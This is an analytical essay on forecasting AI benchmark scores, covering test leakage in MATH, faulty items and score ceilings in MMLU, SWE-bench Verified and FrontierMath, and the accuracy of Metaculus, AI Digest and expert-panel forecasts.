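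Metaculus gave the crowd a baseline score of 55.3 on Barnett's question and 7.1 on the June 2023 question. The higher score doesn't mean that the early forecasts on Barnett's question were better, because it is an average over the question's three years, and forecasters had many months to correct themselves after the first surprise.

### Leaked problems

MATH's problems and solutions are public, so some of the rise may have come from models being trained on test problems. Leaked problems become easy for a model regardless of their difficulty level. Leakage matters even to forecasters who only want to predict the score, because it can speed up late progress on an old benchmark without raising scores on a new one.

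Lewkowycz and colleagues checked Minerva for leakage in three ways. First, they took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had solved with the largest majorities, searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar text, and read the 250 closest matches. None contained the test problems, although some MATH problems do appear elsewhere on the web. Second, they changed the wording or numbers of 20 solved problems and found that Minerva was not clearly more accurate on the originals. Third, they compared Minerva's solutions with the official ones. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one solution was nearly the same as the official text, but most of these were short, and discarding close matches hardly lowered the score. Twenty altered problems is a small sample, but all three checks indicate that leakage doesn't explain the jump to 50.3%.

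Later evidence is more mixed. Functional-MATH, a benchmark from 2024, turns MATH problems into templates and changes the numbers. Huang and colleagues report that in the Functional-MATH study, scores were 58% to 80% lower, in relative terms, on the changed problems, and that GPT-4 was the best model tested. A drop that large would make the original scores almost useless as a measure of ability.

Huang and colleagues found nothing similar in newer models. Twelve doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each of the 279 level 5 problems. The simple version has a new answer but can be solved with the same method. The hard version changes a few words or numbers so that the old method no longer works. The researchers did not let the models use code.

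| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning version | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The simple change lowered scores by an average of 2.5 points across all 18 models. MetaMath, a small model for mathematics, shows the pattern expected from memorisation. It solved 32% of the originals that came from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set, and it scored just 7% on the altered training problems. The three reasoning models in the table show no such pattern. On the 115 problems from the test set, each solved one to four more of the simply altered versions than of the originals. If they had mainly remembered answers, their scores should have fallen on the altered versions, because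 every answer was different.

New questions give a less direct test. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* used language models to write 210 questions based on skills found in MATH, and people revised 130 of them. GPT-4o scored 60.3% on the new questions and 77.5% on MATH, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 49.5% and 72.0%. The new questions are harder by design, so the drop need not come from leakage. For example, if each question required two independent steps and GPT-4o had a 77.5% chance of getting each step right, it would score 0.775 × 0.775, or about 60%.

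The hard changes in *MATH-Perturb* revealed a subtler kind of memorisation. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, and the chance that three chosen at random are sitting next to one another is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker therefore has to be in the middle, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts, and about a third of its wrong answers were 1/12, the answer to the original problem.

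Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude, on hard versions of problems the models could solve in their original form. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods. If o1-mini's 20 errors are typical, reliance on memorised methods accounts for about 8 of the 16 points it lost on the hard versions, and extra difficulty accounts for the rest. This reliance does no harm on MATH itself, where the familiar method is usually right, but it would lower scores on a new benchmark that looks similar and needs different methods.

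## When 100% is out of reach: faulty items in MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

Some benchmark items stay unsolved because the answer key is wrong, the question leaves out something the solver needs, or an automatic test rejects correct work. If 5% of the items have such faults, a system that makes no mistakes scores only 95%.

Faulty items can also raise scores. A lenient test passes flawed work, and a system trained on the answer key can repeat the key's mistakes and be marked correct. A system can therefore score higher than one that answers every item correctly.

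### What a forecaster loses by assuming 100%

Suppose faulty items limit a benchmark's scores to 95%, and its record rises from 80% to 88% in a year. Two forecasters expect the odds to keep growing at that year's rate. One measures the odds against 100%, so they rise from 80/20 to 88/12, a factor of 1.8. The other knows about the faulty items and measures the odds against 95%, so they rise from 80/15 to 88/7, a factor of 2.4.

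| Assumed ceiling | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.1% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| 95% | 91.9% | 93.7% | 94.4% |

If the second forecaster is right, the first forecaster's prediction is 1.2 points too high after one year and 3.4 points too high after three. From the second year on, it is higher than any score that correct work can earn. The first forecaster will also think progress is slowing as results arrive, because growth in the odds, measured against 100%, falls from a factor of 1.8 to 1.5 and then to 1.3, even though ability is improving at a steady rate.

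The loss is smaller for someone who states a wide distribution. Suppose Erin puts 20% of her probability on scores above 95%. If she had spread it over the reachable scores in proportion, she would have given each of them a quarter more probability and improved her log score by 0.22. Farid does this, treating 95% as a hard limit and giving higher scores no probability. If the record then reaches 96%, his log score is infinite.

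A mixture with 90% of the weight on Farid's curve and 10% on Erin's would score only 0.02 worse than Farid's forecast if the ceiling holds. If the record passes 95%, the mixture would score 2.3 worse than Erin's forecast, a heavy but finite penalty. Under the log score, a forecaster should therefore be very sure of a ceiling before ruling out scores above it.

### The errors in MMLU

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024), 14 experts checked 5,700 of the benchmark's questions, 100 chosen at random from each of its 57 subjects. They checked in turn whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option matched the answer key. They looked up the original source where they could. After weighting the subjects by size, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. The standard error from sampling is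 about half a percentage point.

The error rate varies widely by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 of those had the wrong answer in the key, perhaps because of mistakes in copying from a textbook. The experts found 26 faulty questions in logical fallacies and 25 in college chemistry, but none in nine other subjects, including philosophy and college physics. Professional law had an error rate of only 18%, but because it makes up 11% of MMLU, it accounts for about 30% of the estimated faulty questions, almost three times virology's share.

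Faulty virology questions lower the score that models can realistically reach, which can make them look worse at the subject than they are. Ten leading models all scored between 55% and 60% on the full sample, but between 86% and 93% on the 43 sound questions.

The 6.49% does not mean that MMLU's ceiling is 93.5%, because a system can still get the point on many faulty questions.

| Fault | Share of MMLU | Chance that a system with perfect knowledge gets the point |
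|---|---|---|
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | 25% to 100% |
| No correct option | 0.62% | about 25% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | about 50% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 0% |

The shares are the researchers' estimates, and the chances are rough assumptions. A system that has to guess gets the point a quarter of the time, and one that must pick between two correct options gets it half the time. For unclear questions, the chance depends on how easily a reader can work out the intended meaning. Adding the expected points from the faulty questions to the 93.51% of questions that are sound gives a ceiling between 95.2% and 97.3%.

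Memorised answers could raise scores further. Gema and colleagues noticed that models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, and suggested that the models might have seen the questions in training. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because most of the faulty questions in those subjects have more than one correct option, so a model can choose the one in the answer key without having seen the question.

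The researchers also found that removing faulty questions changed the ranking of models, but some of those changes look unreliable. They list GPT-4 at 91% on all 100 human sexuality questions but at 43% on the 83 sound ones. Both scores can't be right, because 91% means only nine wrong answers in total and 43% means about 47 wrong among the sound questions alone.

### MMLU after June 2023

In July 2022, Metaculus's median forecasts for the highest MMLU score were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. GPT-4 came within two points of the 2024 forecast in March 2023, 15 months early. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models released up to December 2025 and found that the highest scores on major benchmarks, including MMLU, had passed 90%. If the MMLU record had passed 90% by June 2025, the 93% forecast was at most about three points too high.

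The same crowd did worse on MATH, where its median for June 2025 was at least 6.8 points too low. The MMLU forecast started from a higher record, which left less room for error. It was still bold for its time, because it exceeded the estimated expert score of 89.8%. That estimate did not fully allow for errors in MMLU's answer key. The crowd put half of its probability above 93%, but with a ceiling between 95.2% and 97.3%, only two to four points above that median were reachable.

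The 2025 forecast is hard to score exactly, because interest in MMLU faded. Metaculus closed the question on 29 June 2025 but had still not resolved it that November. By September 2026, developers could announce a leading model without an MMLU score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the company's new flagship model, reports results on dozens of benchmarks but not MMLU.

Developers gain little by announcing a rise from 93% to 94% on a test that most people consider finished, so the record can stop rising before it reaches the ceiling, even if newer systems would score higher. As a benchmark nears saturation, forecasters should give more probability to an unchanged record and check whether developers still run the test.

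### Limits estimated from a curve

Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so a forecaster could instead fit an S-shaped curve to past records and see where it levels off. Krakauer did this for five benchmarks, using the highest score reached by each date. His curves level off at 94% on MMLU and 92% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

In September 2026, five months after Krakauer's paper, OpenAI reported GPQA Diamond scores for six models, all above the second fitted limit. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%, and the other five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored between 92.6% and 95.3%.

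A limit fitted to an unfinished curve is unreliable because the early part of the curve contains little information about where it will level off. Suppose a benchmark's first two yearly records are 50% and 70%. Given a third record, exactly one simple logistic curve that starts from zero passes through all three. The table shows where that curve levels off for different third records.

| Third record | 80% | 82% | 84% | 85% |
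|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of the curve | 86% | 91% | 98% | 102% |

Changing the latest record by five points moves the estimated limit by 16 points. Scores can vary by a few points depending on the instructions a model receives, the number of attempts, or luck on a small test. More data helps, but Krakauer had only seven records for MMLU and eight for GPQA Diamond, and the S-curves he fitted had four adjustable parameters.

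His results for other benchmarks show the same weakness. The best curve for HumanEval, a programming test, levels off at 104%, which is an impossible score. For MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, a straight line did better than either S-curve. Krakauer compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower values are better. For MMLU, the two S-curves had values of 25.9 and 26.1 and a straight line had 27.0, so the data hardly favoured a curve that levels off.

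A fitted limit also doesn't show whether scores are levelling off because the remaining items are faulty or because current methods have stopped improving. A new method can end only the second kind of plateau. The 94% limit for MMLU is close to the 93.5% of questions that Gema and colleagues found sound, but this is probably a coincidence, since the curve could easily have given another number and the share of sound questions is lower than the highest achievable score.

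### SWE-bench Verified: scores above the supposed ceiling

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix software. Its 500 tasks come from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the system receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. It solves the task if the change passes tests it cannot see. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

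OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 were still faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%. They had found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve, checked 40 of them and judged 14 invalid.

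A later review by OpenAI suggested that the highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified was lower than it had seemed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

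In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description did not mention. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also check the fixes for two other bugs. The remaining seven had other faults.

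The 59.4% error rate applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no system could pass any of them and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from a company that tests language models, listed 17 results above 83.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%. It failed 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty.

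A forecaster who had taken 83.6% as a hard limit in February would have given all of these results zero probability. The older estimate of 90% to 95% was closer, but the record exceeded that range too.

One explanation is that many of the faulty tasks, which OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible, were difficult but passable. A thorough programmer might notice and fix the two undescribed bugs. A model might guess the function name that the tests expect, especially if it follows the project's naming conventions.

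Another is that the models had seen the answers. To find out what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training.

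Memory can help a model solve tasks that it could not solve by ability alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning includes the possibility that the project added this parameter in a later version. The model need not have memorised the fix, but it used information about later changes to the project.

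The narrow tests are the best place to look for this effect. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 34 of the 49 that OpenAI put in that group. It is unlikely to have guessed so many unstated details, so leaked or later information probably contributed to its score. But OpenAI gave examples of what models remembered without saying how many tasks were affected, and it did not test Opus 5. Some narrow tests may also accept the most obvious solution. We therefore cannot tell from the 97.0% score how much of the gain came from better programming.

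Failures are also no longer concentrated in the harder tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 89% of the tasks that reviewers estimated would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, but only 38% of those estimated at one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro, second on the Vals AI leaderboard with 96.4%, passed all 45 tasks estimated at more than an hour and failed 18 shorter ones. The remaining failures could come mostly from bad tests, but a model that had memorized many of the fixes could produce the same pattern.

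Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good work. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of the projects review changes that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Those projects cover only 95 of the 500 tasks, but the finding means SWE-bench Verified can overstate ability as well as understate it.

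Scores also depend on the software around the model, which lets it search and edit files. Claude 3.7, for example, rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with custom software, according to Brand and Denain. Scores also improved significantly when the research organisation Epoch AI upgraded its setup and token limits in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. A plateau can therefore come from how people run a test, even when the tasks are sound.

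OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. As with MMLU, the record may stay where it is because fewer new models are being tested, even if scores have not reached the ceiling.

### FrontierMath Tier 4: a ceiling that moved

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private, which makes leakage less likely. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems, two of them public (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). At the launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

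Epoch AI had corrected the test in between. It first corrected Tier 4 scores in January 2026, when it found that one problem was graded incorrectly and another was worded incorrectly. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved the first problem without receiving credit, and it solved the second once Epoch AI had fixed the wording. The two corrections raised its score by about four points.

In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update ended up addressing errors in 42% of the whole benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

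So 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty. If a correct solver would have lost the point on all 19, the highest score it could get on the original test was 31 out of 50, or 62%. The true ceiling was probably higher, since some errors may not have changed the answer. Still, a forecaster in 2025 who assumed that 100% was reachable could have been wrong by more than 30 points even if they had judged the systems' abilities correctly.

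The correction hardly affects the start of the rise. A score of 5% on 50 problems is two or three correct answers, which would be only 8% of the 31 sound problems. The correction matters far more near the top, because a model that answered correctly probably could not have scored 97.6% on the old set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose but the models' ranking stayed broadly similar.

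OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's own score. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4 in the same table, so most of the rise in scores since 2025 does not depend on OpenAI's access.

A forecasting question about "the Tier 4 record" therefore has to say whether it means the old set or the corrected one.

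### Large steps on small benchmarks

If all 43 problems are scored, each is worth 2.3 points. Epoch AI normally scores models on only the 41 private problems, which makes each worth 2.4 points. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41. One task on SWE-bench Verified is worth 0.2 points, and one MMLU question is worth less than 0.01.

A technical failure can therefore change a score noticeably. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on the original set, three of the 48 private problems counted as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing. The model scored 19%, but would have scored 25% if it had solved those three.

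The steps are even larger on the odds scale. Going from 39 correct answers to 40 raises the odds from 19.5 to 40, and one more correct answer makes them infinite. A trend line in log odds therefore cannot pass through a perfect score, and its slope near a perfect score depends on one or two problems.

Luck also affects scores, even when a system's ability stays the same. If a system has a 97% chance of solving each of 41 problems, independently of the others, it will score 100% about 29% of the time, 97.6% about 36% of the time, 95.1% about 22% of the time and lower than that about 12% of the time.

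Record scores tend to come from lucky runs because only the best score counts. If developers test this system five times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one perfect score is 82%. Real runs are less independent, since a model often fails the same problem repeatedly, but taking the best of several still favours lucky runs. OpenAI's table selects scores in this way, giving each model's highest score across several settings for how long it reasons.

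A smooth probability curve suits such a benchmark badly because it assigns probability to scores that can't occur. On the 41 problems, no score lies between 97.6% and 100%. Forecasters would do better to assign a probability to each possible number of correct answers. For the record to exceed 98%, a system must solve all 41 problems in a single run, including any that are still faulty.

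## Two wider sets of forecasts: whether underestimation is the rule

People cite MATH and MMLU partly because the results surprised forecasters, and examples chosen for that reason make forecasters look worse than they are. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster predicts 40 record scores, about two of the results will be above her 95th percentile, and anyone who remembers only those two will think she always underestimates progress. Progress was slower than forecast on adversarial CIFAR-10, one of the less famous of the four benchmarks in the 2021 contest.

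Questions fixed before anyone knew the results give a fairer test. They are still not a random sample of benchmarks, because organisers usually pick ones on which current systems do poorly. When the best score starts low, it has more room to exceed a forecast than to fall short of it.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament in 2019. It had 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, and accurate forecasters could win money. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the crowd's last forecast on each of them.

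The questions covered record scores on benchmarks, computing hardware, the number of new papers in a field of machine learning, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. For each question, Prieto found the percentile of the result in the crowd's forecast distribution, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. In a statistical test across all 69 questions, the percentiles did not differ significantly from the even spread expected of a calibrated crowd.

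The even spread hid errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated it on computing hardware and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. If half of the results fall above the median and half below, the combined percentiles can look evenly spread even if each half comes from a biased set of forecasts. In a regression, the difference between benchmarks and each of the other categories was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

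The tournament is therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores even on questions that nobody had picked for their surprising results. It is weaker evidence about forecasts near a ceiling, because some of the benchmark questions concerned perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is not capped at 100.

The crowd was also not very accurate. Its average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions about quantities and zero for a flat distribution. If Metaculus used natural logarithms, the crowd typically gave the true value about twice the probability density that a flat forecast would, compared with nearly nine times for all resolved quantity questions. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat one. Prieto suggested that the questions may have been harder than usual, or that forecasters may have worked less carefully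 on them despite the prizes. The comparison between the two sets of questions is rough, since a flat forecast is easier to beat when a question allows a wide range of answers.

Some of the errors came from distributions that were too narrow. When the crowd was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, four times as many results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. The lower tails were too short, just as the upper tails had been for MATH. Among the biggest misses, Prieto found no case in which a paper had changed the outcome just before the deadline, as Minerva's had.

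He found no sign that forecasts over about two years were less accurate than those over less than one, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference. The 95% interval for the change in log score per unit of time ran from −0.002 to 0.002. If the unit was a day, as seems likely, the interval includes changes in log score of up to 0.73 a year in either direction, more than the crowd's average score.

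Prieto warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results and that some of the questions had little to do with AI progress. Some hardware questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts were also for dates before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts on an earlier set of Metaculus questions about AI, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias in either direction, but only 34 of those questions had resolved, too few to analyse benchmarks separately.

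### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A different crowd did much better two and a half years after the tournament's first large surprises. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to the public. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025, including the best score on each of five benchmarks.

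AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results. About 73% said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were not typical forecasters, and one might expect such a group to overestimate progress.

FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified appeared above. RE-Bench, from METR, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. A system scores 0 if it does no better than the code it starts with and 1 if it matches an expert's solution, so scores above 1 are possible. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. The forecast in the table is the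 median of the respondents' medians. The last column gives the odds at the actual score divided by the odds at the forecast score.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Difference | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | 1.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | 1.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points | 2.8 |
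| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | 0.6 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | not a percentage |

Four of the five results were above the forecast, two of them barely. Only Cybench was well outside the range of a normal error, and even there the forecasters had expected the score to rise by 27 points in a year.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals. On SWE-bench Verified, 87.0% of the intervals contained the result, and on Cybench 70.0% did. The average over the five benchmarks was 81%, almost exactly what the respondents had claimed. This is weaker evidence of calibration than the number of forecasts suggests, because all the intervals for a benchmark are checked against the same result, and there were only five results.

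The RE-Bench result has two weaknesses. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven problems. They probably hadn't considered that limit, although the survey's background material included the estimates.

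Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error from 6.3 points to 12.6. An update in July 2025 had also altered most of the benchmark's tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. Respondents who expected slow progress often thought that language models would struggle to interpret the screen. But systems can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface, which few people knew when they made their forecasts.

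### Before and after o3

In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. People who responded before the announcement therefore had very different information from those who responded after it. AI Futures Project helped run the survey, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before the announcement and 275 after it.

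According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was around 30 percentage points too low before o3 and around 10 points too high afterwards. Those errors imply medians of roughly 11% and 51%. By the end of 2024, o3 had already exceeded the earlier group's forecast for the end of 2025.

The nearly perfect forecast of 40% was therefore partly luck. It combined a large group of forecasts that were too high with a smaller group that were much too low, and neither group had a median near 40%. The survey would have looked like another bad underestimate if most people had answered in early December, and like a moderate overestimate if everyone had waited for o3.

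Forecasts on Metaculus moved even further. The crowd's median for the same question was 14% with only five forecasters. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), it was 65.7% with 15 forecasters, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%. The eventual result was well below that range. The estimate had fallen to 42.4% by the time 22 people had taken part. One or two new forecasters can shift the median of such a small crowd a lot, but the overestimate fits what happened in the survey after o3.

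Difficulty ratings led one forecaster, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, to make the same mistake. The forecaster had expected a score clearly above 50% and considered even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a system that could solve most of the undergraduate and graduate problems would score close to 75%. In practice, the levels did not cleanly separate the problems that systems could solve from those they couldn't. Systems could sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument, without the full reasoning the problem was meant to require. The survey and its result also predate Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath's faulty problems.

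### Starting from the wrong score

The survey's largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI saw two likely causes in the explanations a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some did not extend the existing trend and argued only that the benchmark was hard. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a system that does well at hacking competitions might attract scrutiny, but they overestimated the companies' reluctance.

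Another cause of the error was that the survey's background material gave the Cybench record as 35%, when a US government evaluation had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Binksmith and colleagues didn't know about that result while the survey was open. Respondents who forecast 62% expected the odds of success to triple from the 35% they had seen. If they had expected the same growth from 45%, they would have forecast about 71%, which would have removed almost half of the error.

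Wrong starting scores may have affected two other forecasts, in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, but the survey's organisers did not count that score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each task. The highest eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. On FrontierMath, o3 scored about 24% in OpenAI's own tests but at most 18.7% in later tests by Epoch AI, whose tests also determined the final result. The table repeats the calculation for all three benchmarks, keeping the growth in odds that respondents expected and changing only the starting score.

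| | Start respondents saw | Better starting score | Forecast | Forecast from the better start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 83% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | about 51% | about 43% | 40.7% |

All three corrections bring the forecast closer to the result, and on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath they remove most of the error. The calculation is only suggestive, because it assumes that people reasoned from the starting score, and some SWE-bench respondents started from 55% because the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. Still, the respondents seem to have judged the speed of progress better than their forecasts suggest.

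### Whether misses were larger near the ceiling

The forecasts on the four percentage benchmarks only partly fit the idea that closeness to the maximum makes forecasts worse, which implies that errors should grow with the height of the forecast. The median forecasts were 40%, 60%, 62% (Cybench) and 88% (SWE-bench Verified). The errors were 0.7, 12.6, 20 and 7.1 points, or factors of 1.03, 1.8, 2.8 and 1.7 on the odds scale. On both scales, errors rose with the forecast up to Cybench, then fell for SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the four where the forecast was too high.

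The choice of scale matters most when comparing OSWorld with SWE-bench Verified. The OSWorld error is almost twice as large when measured in points, but the two errors are practically equal when measured in odds.

Sorting the benchmarks by their results instead would tend to show larger underestimates near the top even if the ceiling had no effect, because a result that beats its forecast by 20 points is high partly because it beat the forecast. This sorting would also suggest a clearer pattern, since Cybench had the highest result and the largest error, while FrontierMath had the lowest of both. Sorting by the forecast or the starting score avoids the problem because both exist before the result.

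The size of the SWE-bench error also depends on the assumed ceiling. The forecast odds were 1.7 times too high if the ceiling is 100%, 2.2 times if it is 95%, and about five times if it is 90%. A 90% ceiling would make this the worst forecast of the four. Both lower ceilings seemed possible when Epoch AI analysed the survey, but later records of up to 97% make them doubtful.

Respondents who expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified argued that its tasks suited reasoning models, that companies worked hard to improve their scores on it, and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb steeply. Epoch AI agreed with all three arguments and was slightly puzzled that the score had not come closer to 90%. It had run many models on the benchmark, and 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of them. The median forecast of 88% therefore required a single system to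 solve slightly more tasks than all of those models combined.

Other forecasters also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, predicted that the SWE-bench record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the best actual score as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and calls progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. The forecast score implied odds of solving a task nearly twice as high as the actual score did.

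Four benchmarks are too few to show whether a ceiling makes forecasts worse. Even if higher forecasts had always had larger errors, that order would occur by chance one time in 24. The four results also aren't independent.

Forecasters can also be far off on quantities that have no maximum. The survey's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% intervals contained it. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores and slightly overestimated economic indicators. The survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks and far too low on revenue, so the tournament's pattern does not hold for all AI forecasts.

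### The expert panel and Humanity's Last Exam

A panel of experts made another large underestimate in late 2025. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of programming contest problems. When it was released in June 2025, leading models solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without external tools, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*.

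Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and other forecasters to predict the best score on the hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. The 2026 question has not formally resolved, but the result cannot be below 33%, so the median forecast was at least 19 points too low, or too low by a factor of at least three when expressed as odds.

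This underestimate happened near the bottom of the scale, where the ceiling could hardly matter. It also depended on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader's comment on the institute's article points out. When the panel answered, the record was one problem, shared by four models that had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 later solved five. A forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and three more were enough to reach the score expected for 2030.

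Luck could have contributed to such a jump. A system with an independent 20% chance of solving each of 15 problems would solve five or more about 16% of the time. The benchmark's set of problems also changes, so companies have several chances at a high score. A low median was reasonable for a typical new model, but the question was about the best one.

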